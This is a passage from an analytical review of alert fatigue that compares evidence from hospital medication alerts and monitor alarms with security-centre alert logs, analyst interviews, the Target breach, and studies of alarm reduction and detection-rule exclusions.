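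The pharmacists also made 244 recommendations to improve patients' treatment, 158 of them for problems the software had not flagged. A doctor could respond perfectly to every alert and still miss these problems, so the number of alerts a doctor dismisses is a poor measure of how many problems go unnoticed.

### Ignoring almost everything and being right

In the Seoul emergency department, reviewers judged only 28 of the 382 alerts (7%) clinically relevant. They still judged 92% of the doctors' responses appropriate, because the right response to most alerts was to ignore them.

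| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode the alert | Reviewers could not judge the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alerts (28) | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alerts (354) | 8 | 340 | 6 |

A doctor who ignored all 382 alerts without reading them would have been right about 354, or 93%, which is slightly better than the real doctors did. When nearly all alerts are irrelevant, a high share of appropriate responses is therefore as uninformative as a high override rate, because it depends very little on how doctors handle the few relevant ones. The doctors in Seoul overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, a sensitivity of 46%.

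They could still tell many important alerts from unimportant ones, however, following 46% of relevant alerts and at most 4% of irrelevant ones, counting all six uncertain cases as followed. They were much less successful at this than the nurses at the children's hospital, perhaps because a text warning about a drug dose is easier to overlook than an alarm for a lethal heart rhythm.

Park and colleagues suggest that doctors overrode relevant alerts out of a habit formed by many useless ones. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. The researchers deliberately chose 20 medication alerts that doctors often overrode, so the 7% probably understates the quality of the system as a whole. Reviewers agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant, and less about which responses were appropriate. With only 28 relevant alerts, a few different judgements would noticeably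 change the sensitivity.

### Measuring fatigue from a baseline

Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of clinical alerts and found only one that defined a measure of alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy, which assumes that more alerts mean more fatigue, when a study of fatigue should test whether they do. Twelve of the 22 reviews reported the number of alerts and ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

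Ray and colleagues propose a better measure, which has four steps:

1. Decide, from explicit clinical criteria, which responses to alerts are appropriate.
2. Establish how often clinicians respond appropriately during a baseline period.
3. Track this rate over time, and adjust for other influences such as the season and outside workload.
4. Treat a statistically significant and lasting fall as a sign of fatigue, and the size of the fall as its extent.

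This proposal would remove the main flaw of override rates, since sensible dismissals would no longer count as fatigue. It would also show when clinicians had responded poorly to an alert from the start, which suggests bad design more than fatigue. Nobody has tested the proposal yet, and Ray and colleagues describe it as hypothetical.

The figures from Seoul suggest that the rate of appropriate responses can change little even when doctors miss many more relevant alerts. If doctors there had responded correctly to all 382 alerts at first and ignored every one a year later, their rate would have fallen only from 100% to 93%, although they now missed every relevant alert. A researcher could avoid this problem by tracking relevant alerts separately, but at the rate in Seoul, reviewers would have to examine almost 1,400 alerts for each period to find 100 relevant ones.

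The measure would also miss some congestion, because it is designed to detect lasting declines in how well doctors respond. If doctors respond badly on crowded afternoons and recover by the next morning, their average may be stable for years. A lasting decline could also come from desensitisation or learned discounting as easily as from a permanent increase in work. Ray and colleagues recognise that researchers would still have to measure overload, distrust and desensitisation to find out which was the cause.

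None of the clinical studies above meets the proposed standard. Embi and Leonard had a baseline and found a lasting decline, but did not judge whether responses were appropriate. Park and colleagues judged whether responses were appropriate but did not follow them over time. Ancker and colleagues did not judge appropriateness and, for most alerts, had no baseline.

### What nine analysts faced

In clinical software, someone usually has to click on each alert or at least see it, but a security centre's log can hold alerts that nobody has ever opened. Yang and colleagues analysed a log of 115.6 million alerts from one network monitoring tool at the American supercomputing centre described earlier. Each entry gives the time, the type of alert and the network addresses involved. Later entries also show whether a router blocked the address automatically. The researchers had no record of which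 alerts a person examined, or for how long.

Alerts averaged about 134,700 a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and about 25,000 a day between December 2020 and July 2022. The router handled 45% of the alerts in the later period, which left about 13,800 a day for the nine staff. On the same assumptions as before, each would have about 19 seconds per alert instead of 11.

Even 13,800 alerts a day overstates the work, because analysts can dismiss many alerts together. About 2.7 million of the 7.1 million benign triggers in the later period came from outside companies that the centre had hired to test its defences, and another 2.6 million were mostly notices that the monitoring system had failed to record something. Once an analyst recognises a testing company's address, dismissing a thousand alerts from it takes little more time than dismissing one.

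The number of alerts also depends on how the software groups events. When an attacker scans 200 machines, the tool may issue one alert for all of them. Yang and colleagues split these grouped alerts into one per machine to find out which machines attackers had targeted. This turned the later period's 14.4 million alerts into 49.5 million, although nothing more had happened on the network. The number of alerts per analyst is therefore a poor measure of workload unless each alert needs a separate decision.

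The log omits other parts of the work. It covers only one of the centre's tools, and excludes alerts from individual computers and commercial products. Successful attacks also need long investigations. For the 28 attacks with suitable records, investigations took an average of 53 days from start to finish, though the work wasn't continuous. Reports named the analysts involved in 107 attacks, and 65% of those attacks needed more than one analyst.

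Recognising a harmless alert can also take local knowledge. The address that appeared to attack the centre on the most days, 573, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the automatic blocking but had not documented. Yang and colleagues needed two of the centre's analysts and considerable manual work to identify the benign triggers, and still could not explain 24% of the alerts.

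### Attacks among the alerts

In the later period, successful attacks produced 1,114 alerts, or 0.01% of the total, and a single break-in produced 1,101 of them. Without that break-in, the figure would be 13 alerts in 14.4 million, or about one in a million. The 24% of alerts that nobody could explain may also include some from successful attacks that the centre never discovered.

The centre knew of 11 successful attacks during the four years of the log. For four of them, no relevant network alert existed. In one, the attacker took over an account and sent a small number of phishing emails. Account holders noticed two of the four, and other people or tools revealed the other two. Adding analysts to read the network alerts would not have helped with any of them, so they are failures of the detector and not evidence of congestion.

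The network tool did reveal the other seven. The alerts for two of those are missing from the log, and the table shows the remaining five.

| Attack | Related alerts | All alerts that day |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen account used to scan other networks | 22 | 163,878 |
| Previously unknown software flaw | 18 | 124,154 |
| Open connection misused to flood another network | 12 | 17,946 |
| Break-in through a database | 1,101 | 17,839 |
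| Internal account used to mine cryptocurrency | 1 | 24,921 |

Analysts who picked alerts at random would almost certainly have missed the cryptocurrency mining. If they checked 288 alerts a day, the team's capacity in the earlier example, they would have about a 1.4% chance of reaching any particular alert among the roughly 21,000 left after excluding blocked attack attempts. The centre must have been prioritising its alerts well. One reason is that it had written a rule for cryptocurrency mining after the tool failed to detect an earlier attack.

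The large number of alerts in the database break-in probably made the attack easier to find. The compromised machine set off 1,100 alerts in about four hours, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine over a similar period. Yang and colleagues suggest using unusual patterns like this to decide what to examine first. Because the alerts together pointed to one machine, they required less attention than 1,100 separate problems would have.

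Seven detections out of seven cannot show that the centre had enough capacity, because the list includes only attacks that someone eventually discovered. If the analysts had overlooked ten others because they had too many alerts, and nobody had noticed the damage, the record would look the same.

### Was the security centre congested?

The fivefold fall in alerts between the two periods is a poor test of whether the centre had been congested. A congested centre should find attacks faster when there are fewer alerts, but since 2011 this one had discovered almost every known attack on the day it began, with one in 2018 taking a day longer. That left little room for improvement, at least when the delay is measured in days. The centre also introduced automatic blocking and better detection rules between the periods, so even a clear improvement would have had several possible causes.

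Delays of hours could still matter. In the database break-in, the first alert came at 3:44 a.m., two minutes after the attacker got in. An analyst cut off the machine at 7:11. By then, the attacker had used it to scan outside networks and guess passwords. Yang and colleagues do not report what the analysts were doing in between. The alert may have been queued behind others, or too few people may have been awake to look at it.

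A sudden wave of unrelated alerts would help distinguish these possibilities. Early in 2022, a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library, led to a surge of scanning. If the log had recorded when analysts opened each alert, researchers could have compared how long alerts from unchanged rules waited before and during the surge. A longer wait with the same staff on duty would be good evidence that the surge was taking analysts' time away from other alerts.

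The existing data show that detection depends on when people are at work. Over the 20 years for which the centre had reports, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but analysts discovered most attacks between eight and ten in the morning or later in the working day. Discoveries were most common on Mondays and least common on Sundays. The centre operates around the clock, but with fewer staff at night and at weekends. Adding staff at those times would probably shorten delays in detection whatever their cause, but sending fewer alerts would shorten them only if the night staff were spending time on the alerts that were removed.

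## Interviews, surveys and incident reports

Researchers can ask analysts what they were doing while an alert waited and why they dismissed the alerts they opened, neither of which the supercomputing centre's log showed. The answers depend on memory, on who agrees to talk and on what each person means by "false positive". Incident reports cover the rarer cases in which staff failed to act on an alert and serious harm followed.

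### What "99% false positives" refers to

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners online and interviewed 21 at seven security centres, five of them in Britain. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. The 99% in the paper's title is one interviewee's remark, not a measurement. The interviewee, a lead analyst, said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". One survey participant said that 1 in 100 of the alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

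When the researchers asked what counted as a false positive, some interviewees said that most false positives were benign triggers. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% also consists mostly of benign triggers. This is plausible, but nobody sorted that centre's alarms to check. In the supercomputing centre's log, benign triggers made up about half of all alerts.

Benign triggers are common because the people who write detection rules don't know what is normal in each organisation. One security-centre manager had a customer that sold a "drop table", apparently a folding side table. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The rule was poor, but the manager could not switch it off. The alarm is also hard to classify. It could be a benign trigger, because the rule correctly matched the words it was written to detect,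 or a false alarm, because there was no database attack. Another team spent time investigating heavy traffic from a customer to a second company before learning that the customer had just bought that company.

The interviewees described being overloaded and learning to discount alarms. One said that if a badly written rule fires constantly, "nobody's got the time to review all of them". Another had little respect for tools that gave no reason for their alarms. Analysts tended to start with the tools they trusted, and they valued alarms from rules they had written themselves. Prioritizing alarms this way is a rough version of the scoring in the queueing examples, and it helps if the trusted tools are more accurate.

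Analysts at centres that guard other organisations' networks for a fee have a reason to pass on doubtful alarms. An engineer at one such centre said that most analysts were afraid not to raise an alarm with the customer, so they raised many to be safe. This protects the analyst from blame but leaves the customer to check the alarms. It is the same externality as with the two security tools described earlier, except that a person sends the unnecessary alerts.

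### Analysts who were not troubled by false positives

In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten managers and eight analysts from security operations centres. Fifteen of the 18 said that false positives were not a major issue. Five complained about the volume of threat intelligence, the information that organisations buy or collect about attackers and their methods, rather than the volume of alerts. One manager's supply had grown from 17 to 20 terabytes in two months, far too much to examine. The most common complaint was that the security centre did not know which devices were on the network.

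Alahmadi and colleagues suspect that the two studies disagree because "false positive" is a vague term. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kokulu and colleagues defined a false positive as legitimate activity that a system marks as malicious, which covers many benign triggers. The studies also asked different questions, and false positives can be frequent without being a major problem. All of Kokulu and colleagues' participants adjusted their systems when they found false positives. One manager could have eliminated them, but only by missing some real attacks. A centre that has cut its alerts to a number it can handle may have few complaints about false positives and still be missing attacks because of the cuts.

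The type of centre may also matter. Alahmadi and colleagues list five interviewees who named false alarms as a main weakness of intrusion detection systems, all from centres that guard other organisations' networks. By contrast, 13 of Kokulu and colleagues' 18 participants worked for the organisation they protected. Outside analysts know less about what is normal on a customer's network and may have more to lose by not reporting a possible attack.

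Both groups of researchers recruited participants through personal or institutional contacts, and some managers in the 2019 study chose which of their analysts would take part. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how false positives arise and how analysts cope with them, but poor evidence of how many centres have too many false positives.

### Right verdicts without reasons

Interviews record what analysts think of their work but don't measure how well they do it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at a security centre in the German-speaking part of Europe. They gave the analysts six cases from the centre's records, each with one or more alarms, and asked them to decide whether each case was a real problem and explain why. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes, about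 five minutes per case.

| What set off the alarm | Logged events | Real problem? | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Correct explanations (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for weaknesses | 2,034 | No | 12 | 8 |
| A developer's ordinary work | 1,340 | No | 11 | 1 |
| Computer contacting an attacker's server | 2 | Yes | 9 | 5 |
| Windows testing its internet connection | 31,518 | No | 9 | 2 |
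| Data re-sent over unstable wifi | 2 | No | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script | 2 | Yes | 10 | 4 |

The analysts gave the right verdict in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%, but an analyst who dismissed every case would have scored 67%. On the two real problems, they were right in 19 of 24 decisions, a sensitivity of 79%. The paper counts the Windows case as a false alarm, but a footnote describes it as a true one because that machine should not have been making such connections. If the footnote is right, overall accuracy drops to 75%.

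Only 22 of the 60 correct verdicts came with a correct explanation, according to the paper's totals (the results for each case add up to 23). Some analysts copied the name of the alarm as their explanation. Eleven recognised the developer's work as harmless, but only one could say why, and some said it had felt normal.

Triage at this centre therefore seems to be less thorough than its accuracy suggests. At five minutes per case, an analyst would close 12 cases an hour. If a proper examination includes finding the cause of the alarm, analysts properly examined less than a third of these, or fewer than four an hour. A manager who counted closed cases would overestimate the centre's monitoring capacity about threefold.

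Quick recognition is not necessarily bad. The nurses at the children's hospital also seem to have relied on rules of thumb, and they came quickly when it mattered. But quick recognition becomes risky when an attack resembles routine activity. If an intruder took over a developer's computer, the traffic might look just as normal, and an analyst who never knew why the developer's usual traffic was acceptable would not know what to check.

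The low share of correct explanations may partly reflect poor writing, as Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly. Most participants also said they had too little time, although one of the weakest finished in 18 minutes. In an earlier study by Kersten and colleagues, which Moosmann and colleagues cite, four analysts took a median of ten minutes per alert and got 36 of 40 right. Those analysts had to think aloud, which slows people down, so the extra time may not explain their better results.

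Moosmann and colleagues argue that triage is limited by how the data is organised rather than how much there is. Their results fit this, since analysts did equally well on a case with two logged events and one with 31,518. Participants often complained that information was missing when it was available in the logs or the centre's database of devices. But although the amount of data differed between cases, everyone received six cases, so the study cannot show whether triage becomes less thorough as alerts increase. Giving some analysts 12 cases in the same half hour would test that.

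### A survey from a company that sells a remedy

Industry surveys have far more participants than these studies, but companies that sell security software often pay for them. In 2025, Prophet Security, which sells AI software for investigating alerts, published a survey of 282 security leaders. They reported about 960 alerts a day, of which 40% were never investigated. A high share of uninvestigated alerts would help Prophet market its software.

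These figures are leaders' estimates, and leaders may not know what their analysts skip. The figures also depend on whether leaders counted alerts or alarms. Practitioners who advised Alahmadi and colleagues used "alert" for the output of a single tool and "alarm" for what remains after software has combined many alerts. In Alahmadi and colleagues' small survey, 45% of participants received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while some at large companies received more than 100,000, so an average depends heavily on who answers. Even if 40% is accurate, it doesn't show whether the uninvestigated alerts deserved attention.

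### Deaths linked to hospital alarms

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, collects reports of serious incidents. Its *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) lists 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty ended in death, 13 in permanent loss of function, and five in extra care or a longer stay.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a separate database of problems with medical devices, which contains 566 alarm-related deaths, usually dated from 2005 to 2008. The Joint Commission's document dates them from January 2005 to June 2010, probably by mistake. The Joint Commission's press release from the same day (2013) refers to a four-year period, as does *Clinical Alarms* (2011), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) on a summit that the FDA helped to convene. The longer period matches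 that of a different count by the Boston Globe, which found at least 216 deaths linked to alarms on patient monitors in the FDA's database, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission outlines dangers of alarm fatigue*.

None of these totals is a count of deaths from alert fatigue. Fierce Healthcare notes that the FDA's figure includes equipment malfunctions. In the Joint Commission's 98 events, the major contributing factors included:

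- alarms that someone had inappropriately turned off (36)
- absent or inadequate alarm systems (30)
- alarms that staff could not hear in all areas (25)
- improper alarm settings (21)

Nobody can ignore an alarm that is absent or inaudible, so those cases are failures of equipment or layout. Cases in which someone turned an alarm off are harder to interpret, because a nurse may have silenced a monitor because it sounded constantly. Fatigue would then have contributed to the death even though no alarm sounded. The Joint Commission also names alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor but gives no number for it.

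People who blame fatigue may mean different things by it. The 300 participants at the 2011 summit did not settle on a definition. AAMI's summary of their views includes a nurse overwhelmed by 350 alarm conditions per patient per day and a life-threatening event lost among competing signals, which both concern staff attention, but also a patient who cannot rest because of the noise, which does not.

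In the summer of 2010, a 60-year-old man was in intensive care with a head injury from a falling branch. Alarms sounded as his heart rate climbed and his blood oxygen fell, but staff did not respond for about an hour, until a critical alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. By then he had irreversible brain damage, and he died several days later, after doctors withdrew life support. As in the observational studies, staff responded to the most urgent alarm, but their chance to save him had been during the less urgent ones.

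### The Target breach

In late 2013, attackers stole the details of 40 million payment cards from Target, an American retailer, along with personal information about up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and expert analyses:

| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Attackers enter Target's network |
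| About 28 November | Antivirus software detects malicious behaviour on a server |
| 30 November | Attackers install software to move stolen data out, and a second security tool raises urgent alerts |
| 2 December | Stolen data starts to leave the network |
| 2–3 December | Attackers update their software twice, which sets off more urgent alerts |
| 12 December | The Department of Justice contacts Target, which learns of the breach |

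The second tool, made by FireEye, could have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target's security team had not allowed it to. The first urgent alerts came two days before any data left Target's network, so a prompt response might have prevented most of the damage.

According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's security centre in Bangalore noticed the alarm and escalated it to the centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. They suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm, while Kokulu and colleagues describe the reasons for the inaction as unknown.

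Target said that its software narrowed more than a billion logged events a day to a few hundred for its security staff, who opened dozens of cases daily. The team of nine in the queueing example could clear 288 alerts a day, so a few hundred is not obviously too many for a large company. But the public record does not show how many people were on duty in Minneapolis or what else they were handling, so we can't tell from the number of alerts alone whether they were overloaded.

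False alarms may also have made Target unwilling to let software delete the malicious files, so that the response had to wait for a person. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most security centres avoid automatic responses because they don't trust their tools enough to risk interrupting the business. If that was Target's reason, false alarms weakened its defences without taking up any analyst's time.

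### Incidents without a denominator

After a breach or a death, investigators know which alert mattered and can trace it through the records. The staff had to pick it out from all the others, so a failure that looks negligent afterwards may have been a reasonable judgement at the time. The hour's delay in the intensive care case was not extraordinary, since a quarter of the timed alarms from the noisiest monitors on the children's ward that researchers filmed went unanswered for about as long.

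Incident counts can't show how often such delays cause harm. Most reporting to the Joint Commission is voluntary, and the Commission warns that the reports cover only a small proportion of actual events and can't be used to measure their frequency or trend. Reports might rise after a campaign about alarm fatigue, for example, only because hospitals had started to look for it.

Incident reports also omit the number of alarms that staff ignored without harm. The Joint Commission estimates that each hospital has tens of thousands of alarms per day. At just 10,000 a day, about 5,000 American hospitals would have had about 64 billion alarms in the three and a half years over which the Joint Commission counted 80 reported deaths, or 800 million alarms per death. Even if hospitals reported only one death in 100, there would have been 8 million alarms per death. This low rate doesn't show that ignoring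 alarms is safe, because the Joint Commission estimates that 85% to 99% of them need no intervention. Measuring the danger would require knowing the share of genuine emergencies in which a slow response led to harm. Incident reports can't provide that share, because hospitals rarely file one when a patient recovers before anyone arrives.

The cases show that people sometimes fail to act on correct and important alerts, even if most of their dismissals are sensible. In the intensive care unit and at Target, accurate alarms sounded while there was still time to act. The Target case also shows that detecting an attack and escalating the alert may not be enough, because the next person has to act on it.

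Neither case shows that other alerts caused the failure, as congestion requires. Investigators could test this by counting the other alarms in the hour before each missed alarm and comparing that count with the hour before similar alarms that the same staff answered promptly. If more alarms usually preceded the missed ones, even after adjusting for staffing and how ill the patients were, congestion would be a likely cause.

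## What happened when alerts were cut, filtered or suppressed

After an incident, investigators can only compare the alarms that staff missed with the ones they answered. A hospital or security team can also remove useless alerts and see whether people handle the rest better. If staff had been overloaded, they should respond better at once, even to alerts from devices that nobody changed. If they had been discounting an unreliable source, they should respond better to that source once they notice it has become more reliable. If they had time to spare and were judging alerts well, their responses should change little.

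A fair test of whether cutting alerts relieves congestion compares how people respond, before and after the change, to the kinds of alarm that were kept. A fall in the number of alerts doesn't show that congestion eased, because the change was meant to produce that fall. The share of alerts that people answer can also mislead. Suppose a nurse answers 20 of 100 alarms and rightly ignores the other 80, which are useless. If the hospital removes 60 of the useless alarms, the nurse answers 20 of 40, and the response rate rises from 20% to 50% even though the nurse's behavior hasn't changed.

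### Fewer alarms at the bedside

In *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016) found eight studies of attempts to reduce monitor alarms, each in a single hospital. Two were randomised experiments, and most of the others compared periods before and after the change.

| Change | Effect on alarms | Effect on patients |
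|---|---|---|
| Lower oxygen limit in a recovery room (randomised) | 61% fewer | More patients with low oxygen for over a minute (6% against 2%) |
| Disposable wires for heart monitors (randomised) | 29% fewer alarms for lost signals | No adverse outcomes |
| Wider limits and new priority levels in a cardiac unit | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |
| Wider limits, delays, fresh electrodes and earlier end of monitoring on a children's ward | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed sudden deteriorations |
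| Oxygen monitoring for all patients on a ward, with wide limits and delays | 4 per patient per day (earlier number not reported) | Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges |
| Wider limits and new priority levels in a step-down unit | 43% fewer | Not measured |
| Fresh electrodes every day | 46% fewer | Not measured |
| Alarms sent to nurses' pagers after a delay | Downward trend | Not measured |

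Hospitals can remove a large share of their alarms. But three of the eight studies did not measure safety, and Paine and colleagues list no response times among the results of the eight. The studies therefore don't show whether nurses respond faster when they have fewer alarms.

The ward that monitored every patient's oxygen had fewer emergencies even though it had added a source of alarms. Monitoring probably helped because it revealed problems sooner. The new monitors also produced only four alarms per patient per day, so nurses had few extra alarms to answer. This fits the earlier point that a source of few, useful alerts can be worth adding.

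Hospitals can also reduce alarms by monitoring fewer patients, without changing the alarm limits for those who need monitoring. Paine and colleagues cite two programmes that reduced monitoring. One redesigned the order form for heart monitoring so that doctors had to give a reason and each order had a standard duration. The other set criteria for ending continuous oxygen monitoring in children with asthma or bronchiolitis.

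### When the removed alarms were useful

The recovery-room trial by Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman suggests that frequent alarms can be useful. Some patients' monitors sounded when blood oxygen fell below the standard 90%, and others only when it fell below 85%. The lower limit removed most of the alarms, but three times as many patients had low oxygen for more than a minute. Some alarms between 85% and 90% had probably led staff to act, for instance by giving oxygen, before the level fell further.

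The trial measured the combined effect of later warnings and fewer interruptions. If the nurses had been badly overloaded, a 61% cut in alarms should have helped them deal with the remaining ones sooner. Any such benefit was too small to make up for the later warnings. This doesn't rule out congestion elsewhere, because a recovery room may have enough nurses to answer every alarm.

A short delay before the monitor sounds removes a different set of alarms, those for brief dips in oxygen that end by themselves. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites research in which delays of 15 and 19 seconds cut oxygen alarms by about 50% and 70%. In the Dutch newborn unit described earlier, nurses who came took a median of 55 seconds to arrive, so many of the alarms that a delay removes would have ended before anyone got there. However, Rheineck-Leyssius and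 Kalkman calculated that a 15-second delay would also postpone the warning when a patient's oxygen dropped suddenly and severely.

### A neonatal unit with 64% fewer alarms

*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) describes how a Mayo Clinic team targeted low-priority oxygen alarms that stopped without anyone silencing them. In an hour of observation, 3 of 131 such alarms needed intervention, compared with half of the 48 alarms that staff silenced.

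Staff aimed to keep the infants' oxygen between 90% and 95%, and the alarm limits were the same, but the infants spent only half their time in that range, so frequent alarms were almost inevitable. The team gradually widened the limits to 86% and 97% and lengthened the delay from 10 to 20 seconds. The targeted alarms fell from 14 to 5 per patient per hour, and averaged 6 in two later checks. Before the change, they made up about 63% of oxygen alarms, so if the others stayed the same, the total fell by about 40%.

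The team also tried a new sensor, with unclear results. Alarms fell from 10 to 8 per patient per hour when the team introduced it. After the team lengthened the delay, the old sensor produced 6 alarms per patient per hour and the new one produced 8 at identical settings. Different infants took part in different periods, which may explain some of the variation.

The infants still spent 50% of their time in the target range after the change. This is reassuring, but it does not show how low their oxygen fell during the other 50%. McCauley and colleagues did not time staff responses either. Instead, they surveyed about half of the staff before and after:

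| Staff who agreed or answered yes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had witnessed a delayed response to an urgent situation because of alarm fatigue | 37% | 34% |
| Had witnessed harm to a patient because of alarm fatigue | 9% | 3% |
| Parents expressed concern about how promptly staff responded | 51% | 32% |

Only the change in parents' concerns was statistically significant. Parents may have worried less just because they heard fewer alarms go unanswered, even if nurses responded to urgent ones as before. The question about delays was also a poor way to detect improvement over a few months, because anyone who had witnessed a delay years earlier could truthfully answer yes both times.

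Other projects have focused on the number of alarms. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, gave a 56-bed intensive care unit software that helps nurses set alarm limits for each patient. The unit had fewer alarms in the two months after the change than in the two months before. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, reports that adjusting limits by 15% cut non-actionable alarms by 43% without compromising safety. But most of the outcomes it lists are alarm counts, staff skills or fatigue.

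### Better response rates from an easier mix

Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, measured responses to alarms. In a simulated hospital unit, 10 nurses and 20 nursing assistants looked after three mannequins, one connected to a monitor. They also had other work, such as phoning the pharmacy and entering a blood result. Half the participants had the monitor's default settings, which produced 18 alarms. The other half had settings adjusted to the patient, which produced 11.

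| | Default settings | Adjusted settings |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable alarms | 8 | 8 |
| Non-actionable alarms | 10 | 3 |
| Share of alarms addressed | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| Share of addressed alarms handled wrongly | 9.5% | 2.6% |
| Perceived workload score | 57.6 | 52.4 |

Shanmugham and colleagues attribute the higher response rate to having fewer alarms. But all seven of the removed alarms were non-actionable, so the rate could have risen without any change in behaviour. If participants addressed all eight actionable alarms and half of the others, they would address 72% of alarms under the default settings and 86% under the adjusted ones, close to what the researchers observed. Evidence of improved attention would require participants with the adjusted settings to have handled more of the eight actionable alarms correctly.

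The drop in errors, from about 1.2 per person to about 0.2, is better evidence. But here too, the removed alarms may have been the ones people most often handled wrongly. The lower workload score is consistent with useless alarms taking up attention, although it doesn't show that patients were worse off as a result.

The Iranian study of intensive-care nurses cited above has the same problem in a real hospital. Researchers observed 100 hours before and 100 hours after workshops on managing alarms. False alarms fell from 552 to 255, and the share of alarms with an effective response rose from 39% to 47%. But the share rose because total alarms fell from 694 to 522, while the number of effective responses fell slightly, from 270 to 245.

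Nurses responded to 324 alarms themselves, up from 299, and unanswered alarms fell from 298 to 175. Having fewer alarms may have given them more time, but the workshops had also taught them about the dangers of ignoring alarms. True alarms also nearly doubled, so the nurses may have had more reason to respond. A comparison group that received the training but kept its old alarm settings would have helped to separate these explanations.

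### Approval for new clinical alerts

Hospitals can also limit alerts by making them harder to add. In 2013 the Joint Commission prompted accredited hospitals to identify their most important alarms and to have policies for managing them by 2016, and hospitals set up alarm committees in response. In prescribing and records software, a committee that must approve each new alert can restrain the people who request them, who would otherwise have little reason to consider the time an alert takes from others.

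A committee can estimate how much of clinicians' time a new reminder would take. The primary-care network that Ancker and colleagues studied had about 123,000 visits a year. A reminder that appeared at one in five of those visits and took ten seconds to read would use about 68 hours a year. The committee could then ask whether the reminder's likely benefits justify those hours. It could also have the software record for a month when the alert would have appeared, without showing it to anyone, and have an expert check how many of those cases needed action.

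Cutting existing alerts is harder, because an alert that clinicians usually dismiss may still concern a real danger. The kidney alerts in the study by Nanji and colleagues are an example, and a committee would gain more from redesigning them than removing them.

Pruning alerts may also improve responses to those that remain, depending on why clinicians ignored them. If limited attention kept the clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study from accepting more reminders, removing useless ones should lead them to accept more of the useful ones. If the reminders they didn't accept weren't worth accepting, removing those would save time but leave patients' care unchanged. A hospital network could test this by pruning alerts at randomly chosen clinics and comparing their responses with other clinics' responses to the alerts that all of them kept.

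Cutting alerts also has limits. Most alerts at the German university hospital described earlier were irrelevant to the patient even after the hospital adjusted its software. A committee that only approves additions will also leave old alerts in place after the reasons for them no longer apply. It could avoid this by giving each alert an owner and an expiry date.

### Exclusions that nobody removes

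Security teams often reduce alerts by adding exclusions to a detection rule, which are circumstances in which the rule should not raise an alert. For example, one rule raises an alert when somebody deletes or disables important scheduled tasks on a Windows computer. The antivirus program Windows Defender removes and re-adds its own tasks during every upgrade, so each upgrade caused an alert. The rule's maintainer excluded changes made by the computer's own account.

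*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) tracked such exclusions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations copy. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended narrower than they began and 37 wider. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

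A program identified these changes from the text of the rules. When one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, 48 of the 58 detected additions that could be judged (83%) were genuine, so the true number of additions may be closer to 1,360. The 86.7% persistence figure is probably too low, because the program could count an exclusion as removed when a maintainer had later removed a different one from the same rule.

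False alarms seem to have motivated many of the added exclusions. Maintainers described 31% of them with words such as "false positive" or "noisy", compared with 3% of unrelated changes. Established rules also gained exclusions; the median rule was 492 days old when it gained one. The average number of exclusions per rule rose from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026.

Someone interrupted by a noisy alert has a reason to add an exclusion, which may take only one extra line in the rule. To remove the exclusion safely, someone has to find out why it was added, whether the reason still applies and whether anything now depends on it. Nobody is waiting for that work, and the person who does it may get the noisy alerts back.

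An exclusion also removes the usual prompt for reconsidering it, because analysts tend to review a rule when it raises an alert and excluded events raise none. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran offer this explanation but did not test it directly. It fits their finding that 76% of removals came within a year, when someone probably still remembered the change. Exclusions also lasted about as long on rules that were the only ones in the collection covering an attack method (89% were still in place) as on rules with alternatives (86%). However, the first group had only 71 exclusions, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

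Even a written request for review may not get an exclusion narrowed. One rule excludes everything in the two main folders where Windows programs are installed. According to a comment, organisations should replace this with the specific programs they use, such as backup software. The broad exclusion was still there three and a half years later, and every organisation that copies the rule unchanged also excludes both folders.

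An old exclusion may still be needed, because the backup program it was written for may still be in use. SigmaHQ is a shared collection, and a security centre that knows its own network might review exclusions more often. The study measured changes to rules, not how analysts responded to the remaining alerts, so it cannot show that exclusions relieved congestion. But it does show that the loss of coverage usually outlasts the moment when someone needed relief, so a team that adds exclusions during a busy year will probably still have them when the workload falls.

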